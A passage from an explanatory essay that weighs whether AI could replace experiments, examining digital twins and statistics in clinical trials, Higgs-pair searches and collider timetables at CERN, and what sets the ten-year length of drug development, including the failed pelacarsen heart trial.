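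An effect that stands out in a search like this is also likely to be an overestimate. If the true effect size is half as large, the new trial needs about 320 patients per group. The model could pick out the promising group only because AMARANTH had already treated and followed more than a thousand people.

*AI‐driven patient selection can drastically reduce sample sizes* (Tam, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of an Alzheimer's trial in which a model excluded people who were unlikely to get worse. The trial needed 22% fewer participants, but it still had to screen as many people as before. All four researchers worked for the company that makes the model.

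### Predicting how each patient would have fared

Some differences between patients are predictable. If older patients usually decline faster, analysts can allow for each patient's age, and only the part of the outcome that they couldn't predict counts as noise. Let r be the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes, where 0 means a useless prediction and 1 a perfect one. The prediction accounts for a share r² of the variance, which is the average squared difference from the mean. The sample needed is proportional to the variance that remains:

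new sample size = (1 − r²) × old sample size

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of patients needed by a quarter. Halving the number requires a correlation of about 0.7, and cutting it by 90% requires about 0.95.

AI can make these predictions with a digital twin, a forecast of how a particular patient would do on placebo. Developers train the model on past patients, then give it only what doctors knew about each new patient before treatment. The trial still assigns real people to drug or placebo at random. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) explains that if the forecasts are poor, the trial loses the extra precision, but the comparison between the groups remains valid. The European Medicines Agency endorsed one version of the method in 2022.

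So far, digital twins have offered only modest reductions in trial size. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, applied the method to a finished trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The twins' forecasts correlated with the patients' actual decline at 0.36 and 0.305 on two standard scales. Wang and colleagues estimate that the trial could have used 5 to 10% fewer patients.

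Andrews and Collins (2025), in *A digital twin technique using external observational data to reduce sample sizes*, proposed finding each patient's twins among people in an older study. *A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction* reports a simulated Alzheimer's trial of this kind, in which the correlation was 0.4 and the number of patients fell from 2,170 to 1,855. That 15% reduction is close to the 16% the formula gives. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, notes that a simple search for similar past patients has reduced sample sizes about as much as generative AI has. More elaborate models won't help much if the records don't contain the information needed to predict a patient's future.

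Some higher figures count only the placebo group. Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups*, simulated a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab and found that it could have used up to 24% fewer placebo patients. With equal groups, that is up to 12% fewer patients overall. The researchers work for Unlearn.AI, which sells digital twins.

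In *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026), Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, most of whom also work for Unlearn.AI, are more cautious about what a company should rely on in advance. They think past results justify cutting a planned Alzheimer's trial from 1,000 patients to 900. Even that looks slightly generous, because the trial would have to succeed on two scales, and in the most relevant earlier trial the twins reduced the variance by 15.9% on one but only 4.5% on the other. The risk is small, though, since by their calculation power would fall from 90% to no less than 86% even if the twins were useless.

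All these savings come from simulations or finished trials in Alzheimer's disease, so they are estimates of what a future trial could save. A disease with a more predictable course could allow larger savings.

### Replacing the placebo group

Trials could need far fewer patients still if researchers gave everyone the drug and compared them with digital twins alone. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) explores this for two fatal nerve diseases, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and Huntington's disease. If the model's average forecast were exactly right, the trial would need only a quarter as many patients, because not having to estimate the placebo result halves the variance and putting every patient on the drug halves it again.

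But suppose the model was trained on patients treated ten years ago, and better nursing now slows decline by one point on some scale. A useless drug will then appear to slow decline by one point. Adding patients will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. As Yang points out, the trial's own data can't reveal the error, because every patient in the trial received the drug. The obvious way to check the model is to run a trial with a placebo group.

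### Stopping early and changing course

Trial organisers often don't need to collect all the events they planned for. The trial behind *Closed loop stimulation reduces the incidence of atrial high-rate episodes*, which compared two pacemaker settings, was designed around 230 events. The organisers planned to check the results after a quarter, half and three quarters of those events, and allowed for a 2% loss of power from doing so.

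Trial organisers have to plan their looks at the interim data because each one adds another chance of a false positive. Five looks at a useless drug, each at the 5% level, raise the overall false-positive rate to about 14%. Organisers therefore set a much stricter threshold for the early looks.

Stopping early helps most when the designers underestimated the drug's effect. Suppose they plan for 844 events because they expect a 20% cut in risk, but the drug halves it. At the first look, after 211 events, the effect will typically be five standard errors from zero, enough to pass a very strict threshold. If the cut really is 20%, the trial will usually have to run much longer. Teslo accepts that trials can end early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but doesn't see this as a general solution to slow drug development. A short trial also leaves less time for side effects to appear.

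An adaptive design lets organisers change a trial while it is running, under rules they fixed in advance. They might begin with four doses and a placebo, with 100 patients planned for each, and drop the three weakest doses halfway. The trial would then need 350 patients instead of 500. This works only if results arrive while the trial is still recruiting. If recruitment takes one year and the outcome takes three years to measure, every patient will have joined before anyone knows which doses to drop.

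### Using prior knowledge

The usual 5% significance threshold is the same for a wild guess as for a drug that everyone expects to work. Bayesian statistics takes such expectations into account by starting with a probability based on earlier evidence and updating it as results come in.

Osteoporosis drugs show how much difference this could make. Teslo writes that 83.7% of large late trials of these drugs succeed, because tests in rats predict the results unusually well. The trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are uncommon. Someone who knew only that success rate would start with odds of about five to one that the next drug works. To become 95% sure that it works, she would need results about 3.7 times as probable if it does as if it doesn't. If a working drug cuts fractures by 20%, about 210 fractures would typically be enough,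 which is a quarter of the 844 in the table.

This is good support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that scientists demand more data than a careful reasoner needs. But she would know much less about how well the drug works. With 210 fractures and an estimated cut of 20%, the 95% interval would run from a 39% cut to a 5% increase. A doctor choosing between two drugs would want a narrower interval. Her starting odds also came from earlier trials with thousands of patients, so a reasoner can manage with less data only in fields where others have already gathered such evidence.

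### What intelligence cannot reduce

No analysis can remove variation that nothing measured beforehand predicts, and for rare events that is almost all of the variation. Suppose half the patients in a trial have a 1% chance of a heart attack in the coming year, the other half have a 3% chance, and an AI can tell exactly which half each patient is in. Its forecasts will still have a correlation of only about 0.07 with what happens, because nearly everyone in both halves won't have a heart attack. Adjusting for the forecasts would reduce the number of patients the trial needs by half of one percent.

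The AI could recruit only the high-risk half. That would cut the number of patients needed by a third, but the trial would need as many heart attacks as before. To need fewer heart attacks, the AI would have to test a drug with a larger effect or accept a less certain answer.

For a drug with an effect of a given size, the evidence on digital twins favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect experiments to keep limiting progress. The AI methods offered so far could reduce the number of patients by around 5 to 15% in a trial that keeps its placebo group. Finding drugs with larger effects, as Amodei suggests, could reduce the number tenfold, but the statistics can't show how many such drugs exist.

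A new trial of lanabecestat in slow decliners would be a useful test of whether AI can find large effects that people have missed. Its organisers would have to fix the model and the outcome in advance, then randomly assign a few hundred patients to drug or placebo. If the 46% benefit held up, and similar searches succeeded for other failed drugs, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger case. If such benefits usually vanished in new patients, it would mean that the drugs had failed because they did not work, not because the original trials were too large or badly analysed.

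## Whether particle physics needs better analysis or a bigger machine

Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator. His claim is easier to check than most claims about superintelligence, because physicists publish how much of each advance came from better analysis and how much from extra collisions.

### How a collider produces data

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Magnets steer two beams of protons around it in opposite directions at almost the speed of light, and the beams cross inside large detectors. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, but most of the interesting ones decay at once, so physicists infer them from the particles they decay into. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, each run their own detector and check each other's results. In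 2012 both found the Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why other particles have mass.

The protons travel in bunches, and two bunches cross inside a detector up to 30 million times a second. In 2023 each crossing in ATLAS produced about 62 collisions on average. Physicists measure the total as integrated luminosity, in units called inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹), and use it to predict how often a process should have happened:

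expected events = cross-section × integrated luminosity

The cross-section measures how likely the process is. If it is one femtobarn, the process should happen once for every inverse femtobarn of data.

Many physicists now want to observe Higgs bosons produced in pairs, because the rate would show how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. Harris (2026), in *ATLAS and CMS narrow in on double-Higgs production*, writes that the LHC should produce only one pair for about every 1,500 single Higgs bosons. The cross-section for producing a pair is about 32 fb at the LHC's earlier energy and 36 fb at its most recent one. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Study of Higgs boson pair production* (2025) used 308 fb⁻¹ of data collected between 2015 and 2024. At those cross-sections, the collisions should have produced roughly 10,600 pairs.

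Higgs boson pairs are much harder to find than to make. The search looked for pairs in which one Higgs boson decays into two bottom quarks and the other into two photons, which happens in only 0.26% of pairs. That leaves about 28 pairs. The detector and the first round of selection lose most of those, so ATLAS expected about five pairs among the 6,116 events it selected.

ATLAS also has to discard nearly all its data immediately because it could never store everything. Custom electronics called the hardware trigger keep fewer than 100,000 crossings a second, and software then cuts these to about 3,000. Only about one crossing in 10,000 is saved, so no future AI can reanalyse the others.

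### From a hint to a discovery

Physicists usually report a search result as a number of standard deviations, which compares the excess of events with the typical size of a random fluctuation. When the background is large, this is roughly:

significance = signal events / √

Suppose physicists expect 100 background events and 30 signal events in a search. The background typically fluctuates by about 10 events, so the signal has a significance of three standard deviations. With 2.8 times as much data, they would expect about 278 background events and 83 signal events. The background would then typically fluctuate by about 17 events, and the significance would rise to five standard deviations.

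Significance therefore grows as the square root of the amount of data, as the precision of a drug trial does. Physicists usually call an excess of three standard deviations "evidence" and one of five a "discovery", and going from three to five takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as much data. Background alone produces an excess of three standard deviations about once in 740 searches, and one of five about once in 3.5 million. Physicists require five for a discovery because they look in many places, and *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) explains that with so many searches, flukes of three standard deviations are bound to turn up somewhere.

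The square-root law works well in practice. The photon search had 2.2 times as much data as its predecessor, so the law implies a gain in significance of about 48% (√2.2 ≈ 1.48). ATLAS attributed a 50% gain to the extra collisions.

*Improved analysis of non-resonant Higgs boson pair production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) reports a newer search for Higgs pairs that decay into two bottom quarks and two tau particles, which are heavier relatives of the electron. With 196 fb⁻¹ of data, ATLAS expected a significance of only 1.2 standard deviations if current theory is right. By the square-root law, ATLAS would need about 17 times as much data, or 3,400 fb⁻¹, to expect a discovery from this search alone.

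### The timetable for bigger machines

CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 to turn it into the High-Luminosity LHC, which will produce collisions much faster but at almost the same energy (CERN, 2026). Engineers are replacing more than 1.2 kilometres of the machine, according to CERN's *The road to HiLumi*. CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024) allows 47 months for the shutdown, with the first beam in June 2030.

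CERN wants the upgraded collider to bring each detector's total to 3,000 fb⁻¹ by the early 2040s, and Zerlauth (2025) gives the project's budget as about $1.5 billion. IJCLab, a French laboratory, announced in *ATLAS sets record limits on Higgs boson self-coupling* (2026) that the final months of running should raise the data to about 1.5 times the 308 fb⁻¹ already analysed. That leaves roughly 2,500 fb⁻¹ to collect. At Zerlauth's minimum of 250 fb⁻¹ a year, this would take ten of the eleven years before the LHC's planned retirement in 2041. That schedule leaves little room for delay, and Nahn (2026) reported in May that both detector upgrades were under schedule and cost pressure.

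The proposed successor is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new 90.7-kilometre ring. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* puts the cost of its first phase at 15 billion Swiss francs, about $19 billion. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the council that governs CERN made this phase its preferred next project and set 2028 as the target for a decision. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) says operation could begin in the late 2040s.

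If the FCC starts in 2047, its first phase will look roughly like this:

| Stage | Years | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the design, reaching agreement and finding the money | 2020–2028 | 8 years |
| Preparing the site and building | 2028–2047 | 19 years |
| Taking data | 2047–2062 | 15 years |

Analysis doesn't have its own row because physicists do it while the machine is running. Even if AI could analyse every collision instantly, that would save only the last year or two.

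Getting agreement to build the collider may be the hardest stage to speed up. Swissinfo reported a funding gap of about 4 billion francs, and Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has doubts about whether the project is affordable. France and Switzerland also have to consult the public. A better design might persuade some governments, but they could still spend the money on defence. As Canelli (2026) recalls in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, the US Congress cancelled a collider more powerful than the LHC in 1993, after construction had begun.

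AI has more room to help with building the machine. The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante reports in *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) that the tunnel makes up half the construction cost, so cheaper digging would save a lot of money. Some of the 19 years probably depends on money too, since CERN will also be paying to run the LHC until 2041.

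### How much better analysis is worth

The tau search shows how much physicists can gain without a new machine. Its expected significance was 65% higher than in the previous version, but the added collisions improved it by only about 15%. Dividing 1.65 by 1.15 leaves a gain of about 43% from everything else. By the square-root law, matching that gain with more collisions would take about twice as much data (1.43² ≈ 2). The LHC took four years to collect the 140 fb⁻¹ used in the previous version, so better methods improved the search roughly as much as another four years of data would have.

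Much of this came from machine learning. ATLAS trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to score how closely each event resembles a Higgs pair. A second transformer became better at recognising the sprays of particles that bottom quarks leave behind. The same conversion gives the value of each improvement in the two searches:

| Improvement | Search | Gain in expected significance | Equivalent increase in data |
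|---|---|---|---|
| New event classifier | Taus | 15–20% | 1.3–1.4 times |
| Better recognition of bottom quarks | Taus | about 10% | 1.2 times |
| Better recognition of bottom quarks | Photons | about 20% | 1.4 times |
| Fit that corrects the measured energies | Photons | about 5% | 1.1 times |

The gains are even larger over a longer period. In 2019 ATLAS and CMS expected their combined searches for Higgs pairs to reach about four standard deviations with 3,000 fb⁻¹ each. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025) forecasts more than seven from the same amount of data. CERN would have to collect about three times as much data to get that improvement from collisions alone. The two teams consider even the new forecast conservative, because past advances in experiment and theory have improved results more than extra data alone would have.

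Amodei's remark therefore understates what analysis can do, at least for rare processes that the LHC already produces. The 10,600 pairs are also a reason to expect further gains from analysis, because physicists would have their discovery if they could pick out even fifty of them with no background.

The signal is hard to identify because other collisions leave almost identical debris. Pairs of top quarks also produce bottom quarks and taus, and the neutrinos that would help to tell the two apart escape undetected. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any given rate of false alarms, no test can beat one based on how much more likely the measurements are under one explanation than under the other. If the measurements are equally likely either way, even a superintelligent physicist can only guess. It isn't clear how close today's classifiers are to the best possible test.

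Better theory could help too. In the tau search, the limited number of collisions accounts for 60% of the squared uncertainty, and imperfect models of the signal and background account for 35%. The largest modelling error comes from calculating how many Higgs pairs to expect, and theorists could improve that calculation without an accelerator. But removing all systematic errors would tighten the search's expected limit only about as much as having 1.5 times as much data.

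Physicists also can't use analysis to tell whether they have been lucky. ATLAS expected 1.2 standard deviations from the tau search but observed 2.6, because it saw a signal 2.6 times as large as theory predicts. If the theory is right, chance would produce an excess at least that large about one time in 20. CMS has ruled out rates more than four times the prediction, which doesn't exclude the ATLAS value. Any stray background events that caused the excess are already in the data, so the surest way to check whether it was chance is to record new collisions.

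Having an AI reanalyse the same events in a thousand ways could make a false discovery more likely, as extra looks at a drug trial's data do, because each analysis is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a real effect. Physicists therefore set their criteria for selecting events before they look at the events that could contain the signal.

### AI in the trigger

A better trigger improves the data themselves by keeping useful collisions that would otherwise be lost. Smidt describes neural networks built into the detectors' electronics that reach a decision in less than 50 nanoseconds. A large language model would be far too slow for this, however intelligent it was.

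New triggers in the LHC's last run made ATLAS's measurement of one rare way of producing Higgs pairs 20% more precise, equivalent to collecting about 1.4 times as much data in that period. Not all of the improvement was due to AI, and the new triggers could not recover collisions that ATLAS had already discarded.

The trigger could matter most in the search for a particle that nobody expects. Engineers program it to keep patterns physicists consider promising, so it might discard an unfamiliar particle every time one appeared. A network trained to notice unusual events could save some of them. The detectors also store a small random sample of events the trigger would have rejected, but that sample is unlikely to include a rare particle.

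### The muon's magnetism

For the muon, calculation did more than make a result more precise. A muon is like an electron but about 207 times heavier, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. In the simplest quantum theory, the strength of that magnet, g, is exactly 2. Other particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise g by about 0.1%, and undiscovered particles would change it too. Physicists therefore measure g−2, calculate how much known particles should contribute to it, and check whether the two values differ.

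Between 1997 and 2001, experimenters at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York circulated muons in a magnetic ring and measured their anomalous magnetic moment, which was slightly higher than theory predicted. In 2013 the ring went by barge and truck to Fermilab, near Chicago, where a new team took data from 2018 to 2023. They collected more than 21 times as much data as Brookhaven. Statistical error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so theirs was about a fifth of Brookhaven's. Their final result, in June 2025, had a total uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

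The measured value was almost six standard deviations above the prediction that theorists had agreed on in 2020. That would have been enough to announce that something unknown was affecting the muon. But a few days before the Fermilab team published, the theorists replaced their prediction with a new one, which was within one standard deviation of the measurement.

The difficult part of the prediction is the contribution of quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons. In 2020 theorists worked it out from decades of experiments in which electrons collided with positrons, their antiparticles. A team called BMW instead calculated it on supercomputers from the equations of the strong force, dividing space and time into a fine grid. In 2021 the team published a value much closer to the muon experiments' result. Other groups confirmed important parts of the calculation, and the 2025 prediction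 relies on such calculations.

This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because computation replaced a whole set of experiments and overturned the conclusion drawn from them. More computing power would also help now. The prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, so another ten years of muon measurements would add little until the theory improves.

Physicists still needed the ring, because the theorists had worked out what the known particles do, and only a measurement could show whether anything else was there. It may also take further measurements to explain a disagreement between experiments. In 2023 physicists in Novosibirsk repeated the most important of the electron–positron measurements and got a higher value than earlier teams, which would bring the older method's prediction closer to the new one. Nobody has yet explained the difference.

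### Energies that no collider has reached

A collider can't make a particle whose mass requires more energy than the collision provides. The LHC's protons collide at 13.6 trillion electronvolts (TeV), but each proton's energy is divided among its quarks and gluons, so collisions between them usually have much less. If a new particle needs 20 TeV, the LHC has never made one, so its data contain none for a classifier to recognise.

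Physicists can sometimes detect a heavy particle indirectly, from small effects at lower energies. In the early 1990s they used precise measurements from an earlier CERN collider to estimate the mass of the top quark. Fermilab discovered the particle in 1995, at about the mass they expected. But physicists already had strong reasons to think a top quark existed and knew how it should behave. With an unknown particle, many candidates could produce the same small effect.

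The FCC's first phase would rely on this indirect method. It would collide electrons with positrons at no more than 0.365 TeV, far below the LHC's energy, and produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years. The High-Luminosity LHC should make about 380 million, but the FCC's collisions would be much cleaner and so easier to measure precisely. Collisions at around 100 TeV would require a second machine in the same tunnel, which Superinteressante expects only after 2070.

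For heavy unknown particles, Amodei is right that physicists need a bigger accelerator more than better analysis. His view also fits the rest of the evidence better than the other two views. Improvements in analysis equivalent to having two or three times the data are substantial, but they took years, and CERN still expects to need the upgraded collider to measure Higgs pairs properly.

The shutdown will be a good test of how much further analysis can go. The LHC will produce no collisions until June 2030, so progress on Higgs pairs has to come from data that ATLAS and CMS already have. IJCLab thinks that evidence at three standard deviations is possible in the coming years if physicists combine both detectors and several kinds of decay. To reach five, they would need further improvements equivalent to having 2.8 times as much data. If AI raised the expected significance to five before the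 beams return, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a strong example of thought replacing a billion-dollar experiment. The expected significance is a better measure of progress than the observed one, which a lucky fluctuation could raise without any improvement in the analysis.

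## What sets the length of a clinical trial

AI could save more time in medicine than in particle physics, because much of the wait for a new drug comes from contracts, approvals and the search for patients. Amodei and Teslo disagree about how much of that wait better drugs would remove.

### The phases

A drug company usually tests a new drug in three phases. In Phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take increasing doses so doctors can learn what the body does with the drug and how much is safe. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it while doctors look for signs that it works and settle on a dose. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or a comparison treatment, and regulators rely mainly on the result when deciding whether to approve the drug. Some companies also run Phase IV studies after approval to look for rare harms in everyday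 use.

About 8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials are eventually approved. This estimate comes from multiplying the success rates at each stage, which BIO, the trade association of American biotechnology companies, calculated from the outcomes of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020. About 52% of drugs got through Phase I, 29% of those got through Phase II, and 58% of the remainder got through Phase III. Regulators approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps sick people.

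Moore and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the trials behind new drugs approved in the United States from 2015 to 2017 cost a median of $48 million, or roughly $41,000 per patient. A trial with 10,000 patients can cost more than ten times the $48 million median.

The whole sequence takes about a decade. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and collects data on them, reports a median of ten years from the start of Phase I to approval for 2025 (*Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval*, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists the company's figures for the two years before as 9.7 and 8.9 years. An earlier edition of IQVIA's report gave a different figure for 2024, 9.3 years, so a difference of a few months between years may not reflect a real change.

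### Where the ten years go

Before the first patient joins a trial, the company has to write a plan, make the drug, sign contracts with hospitals and get ethical approval, a stage trial managers call start-up. Hospitals may then take a year or more to recruit enough people who have the right disease, fit the entry rules and agree to take part. Doctors treat and follow the patients for as long as the outcome takes to appear. After the analysis, there is a gap while the company reads the results, raises money and plans the next trial. At the end, a regulator reviews all the evidence.

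The median trial took more than 16 months to recruit its patients in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that the gaps between trials typically added 17 months to a drug's development in 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish a standard review about a year after the company applies for approval.

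These figures allow a rough budget for a drug that goes through three trials, one after another, each with the median recruitment time:

| Part of the ten years | Months | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients for three trials | 48 | The number of suitable patients, and how fast hospitals find them |
| Gaps between trials | 17 | Money, planning and talks with regulators |
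| Regulator's review | 12 | Rules and staffing |
| Everything else: start-up, treatment, follow-up and analysis | 43 | Partly biology, partly administration |

These estimates are rough. Phase I trials tend to recruit faster than the median, and big Phase III trials more slowly. Doctors also begin following the first patients before they have found the last ones, so recruitment and follow-up overlap for some of the 48 months. But going by the table, biology seems to account for well under half of the delay in a typical programme. If AI could remove everything except the last row, a ten-year programme would take about three and a half years, a 2.8-fold speed-up.

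The gaps between trials are clearly administrative. They added 32 months in 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted research, but only 17 months in 2024, and human biology did not change in that time.

Recruitment is harder to classify. A hospital that loses weeks to paperwork could work faster, but no reform can increase the number of patients with a disease that affects one person in a million. IQVIA's figures show that in 2025 companies made their trials slightly simpler, with fewer entry rules and somewhat fewer participants, but recruitment still took longer than the year before. IQVIA attributes this largely to the number of cancer trials.

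### Success and speed

In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei answered that trials will become much faster as AI gets better at designing drugs, and suggested that they could plausibly take a year.

Teslo objects that this answer confuses the success rate, which is the chance that a drug turns out to be safe and effective, with speed, which is the calendar time between starting an experiment in people and having the result. Recruiting a thousand patients at ten hospitals and shipping temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states take as long for an effective drug as for a useless one. If AI doubled the success rate, companies would run half as many programmes for each drug approved, but each successful programme would still take ten years.

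That is true of a single drug, but patients often wait through the development of more than one. If a company can afford only one programme at a time, and its first two drugs fail in Phase III before the third succeeds, patients wait for three programmes. A better success rate might have reduced that to one. Amodei's improvement would therefore bring many treatments to patients sooner, even if no trial became shorter.

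Teslo also considers a stronger version of Amodei's case, in which AI makes success nearly certain and trials might become a formality, however long and expensive they remained. Her answer distinguishes learning trials from validation trials. Researchers run learning trials, which are small and early, to find out how a drug behaves in people, how the disease responds, and what to try next. They run validation trials, which are large and late, to prove that the drug works and is safe. Phase I and much of Phase II consist of learning trials, while Phase III consists mostly of validation trials.

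She thinks AI will not get near certainty without many more learning trials, because developers have trained most drug-design systems on data from cells in dishes and from animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Learning trials are short enough for researchers to run several in a row and adjust the drug or the dose each time.

Validation trials are slow because a company has to show a benefit on some outcome, and in chronic diseases the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as disability, organ failure and death, take years to appear. In the extreme case, showing that a drug against ageing prolongs life would mean following large numbers of people for decades.

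### The osteoporosis trials

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mainly in women after the menopause, is the closest thing medicine has to a test of Amodei's idea. Researchers remove a rat's ovaries, which causes similar bone loss, and see whether the drug prevents it. These tests predict the results in people so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases.

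Trials that measure fractures follow 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion each, according to Teslo. Fractures depend on patients' age, their other illnesses and whether they fall, as well as on bone strength.

Those figures work out to about $50,000 to $60,000 per patient, not far above the median for trials in general. Osteoporosis trials are expensive because they enroll many patients, and better prediction in rats does not reduce that number.

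Companies have largely stopped developing osteoporosis drugs. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development, and Teslo blames the cost of proving a benefit. That cost probably matters a great deal, but cheap generics have been on sale for years, which limits what a company could charge for a new drug. Generics also make the trial harder, because a new drug may have to beat an existing treatment that already prevents many fractures.

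She supports her broader point about money with a 2015 study by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA based about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. For solid tumours, the share was about half. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%, because a shorter trial leaves the company more years to sell the drug under patent.

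So a slow trial can prevent a drug from being developed. Even if an AI system designed a dozen excellent osteoporosis drugs in an afternoon, a company that could pay for only one large trial might still choose to test a leukaemia drug, because that trial would be shorter.

### The pelacarsen trial

The osteoporosis trials are slow even though the drugs usually work. Lp(a)HORIZON, a heart trial, took nearly seven years to show that a drug did not work.

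The trial tested pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a). This particle carries cholesterol in the blood. About one person in five has a high level, which is mostly inherited and barely responds to diet or exercise. People with high levels have more heart attacks and strokes. Pelacarsen is a short strand of modified genetic material that blocks the liver's instructions for making one of the particle's proteins.

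A learning trial of 286 patients had already shown, within about a year, that pelacarsen sharply lowered Lp(a). In December 2019, the drug company Novartis started a validation trial to test whether this would prevent heart attacks. The trial enrolled 8,323 people in 42 countries, all with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). Each received a monthly injection of either pelacarsen or placebo.

Lp(a)HORIZON was an event-driven trial, so it would end once a set number of outcomes had occurred. Moreira, Peres Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Five Trials, Five Different Questions*, give the target as 993 events, each a death from cardiovascular causes, a heart attack, a stroke or an urgent operation to reopen a blocked heart artery. The organisers planned to follow every patient for at least two and a half years and expected the whole trial to take about six. By the usual formula, 993 events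 would give a roughly 90% chance of detecting a 19% cut in risk.

Novartis first expected a result in the first half of 2025. BioSpace's *5 Clinical Readouts to Watch in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company postponed it by a year because patients were having fewer heart attacks and strokes than expected. By June 2026 the date had slipped again, to the second half of the year, according to Blaha's slides, *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (2026).

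Nobody outside the trial's safety committee could know why. The company could count events but not see which group they came from, so a low total might have meant that pelacarsen was working. Myles Minter, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, guessed instead that patients were taking their statins and other heart drugs reliably. He seems to have been right, because the placebo group did just as well as the treated one.

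Each successful heart drug prevents some of the events that the next event-driven trial has to count, so progress in treating a disease lengthens the trials of later treatments. AI could lengthen them further if it produced several good heart drugs at once.

Novartis (2026) announced on 4 September 2026 that the trial had missed its goal, and the full figures followed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 7 November. The drug had done what its designers intended in the blood, lowering Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). Cho, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Pelacarsen and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with High Lipoprotein(a)*, report what happened to the 8,322 patients they analysed, over a median of 4.7 years:

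| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had an event | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Hazard ratio, all patients | 1.02 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.15) | |
| Hazard ratio, patients with Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL | 1.00 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.15) | |

The percentages imply about 1,015 events, slightly more than the target. That was enough to make the disappointing result informative, because the interval largely rules out a reduction in risk above 10%.

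The number of patients who stopped treatment early doesn't explain the failure. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis' failed cardiovascular trial offer 'little silver lining' for rivals* (2026) reports that 35.1% of the pelacarsen group stopped their injections early, against 18.3% of the placebo group. If the drug really cut risk by 20% and all of those pelacarsen patients had stopped on the first day, the other 65% would still have benefited. The trial would then have shown a cut of about 13%, which lies outside the interval.

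Cardiologists have offered other explanations. High Lp(a) may only accompany whatever causes heart attacks, or the drug may have come too late, since these patients already had diseased arteries. Genetic studies had made it seem likely that high Lp(a) causes heart disease, because people who inherit genes for it have more of the disease. The genetic and trial findings could both be correct, because those people have high levels from birth, while the trial lowered Lp(a) for about five years in people who were already ill.

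In NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026), the Stanford cardiologist David Maron suggests that the trial should perhaps have required a higher Lp(a) level for entry. This seems less promising, because HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) gives the median level at the start as 236 nanomoles per litre. More than half of the patients would therefore have met the strictest entry threshold in the four rival trials, 200 nanomoles per litre.

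Those four trials had all begun before Novartis had a result, so their designers could not learn from pelacarsen's failure. They test three other drugs from Amgen and Eli Lilly, which plan to include about 46,000 patients in total. Amgen expects the first result in early 2028, and its last trial should finish in October 2031. If the companies had waited for Lp(a)HORIZON, they could have designed better trials or saved their money, but any successful drug would have reached patients years later.

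This is a difficult case for Yudkowsky and Soares. Experts had years of genetic data, a plausible mechanism and a drug that lowered Lp(a) as designed, and most of them expected it to work. Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led the study, told NPR he was shocked. A much better reasoner might have given more weight to the difference between a lifetime of low Lp(a) and five years of it. But the earlier data were consistent with both a useful drug and a useless one, and if regulators had accepted the fall in Lp(a) as proof, doctors could now be giving a useless drug to millions of people.

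### What a one-year trial would take

The size of the drug's effect matters most for an event-driven trial, and neither Teslo's success rate nor her speed quite captures it. Even a drug that is certain to work may have only a small benefit.

The patients in Lp(a)HORIZON had events at a rate of about 2.6% a year. A trial of similar people would need to follow roughly 36,000 patients for a full year to detect a 20% cut in risk, which would make it larger than almost any previous heart trial. If the drug halved the risk, about 4,500 patients would be enough, which is an ordinary size for a heart trial.

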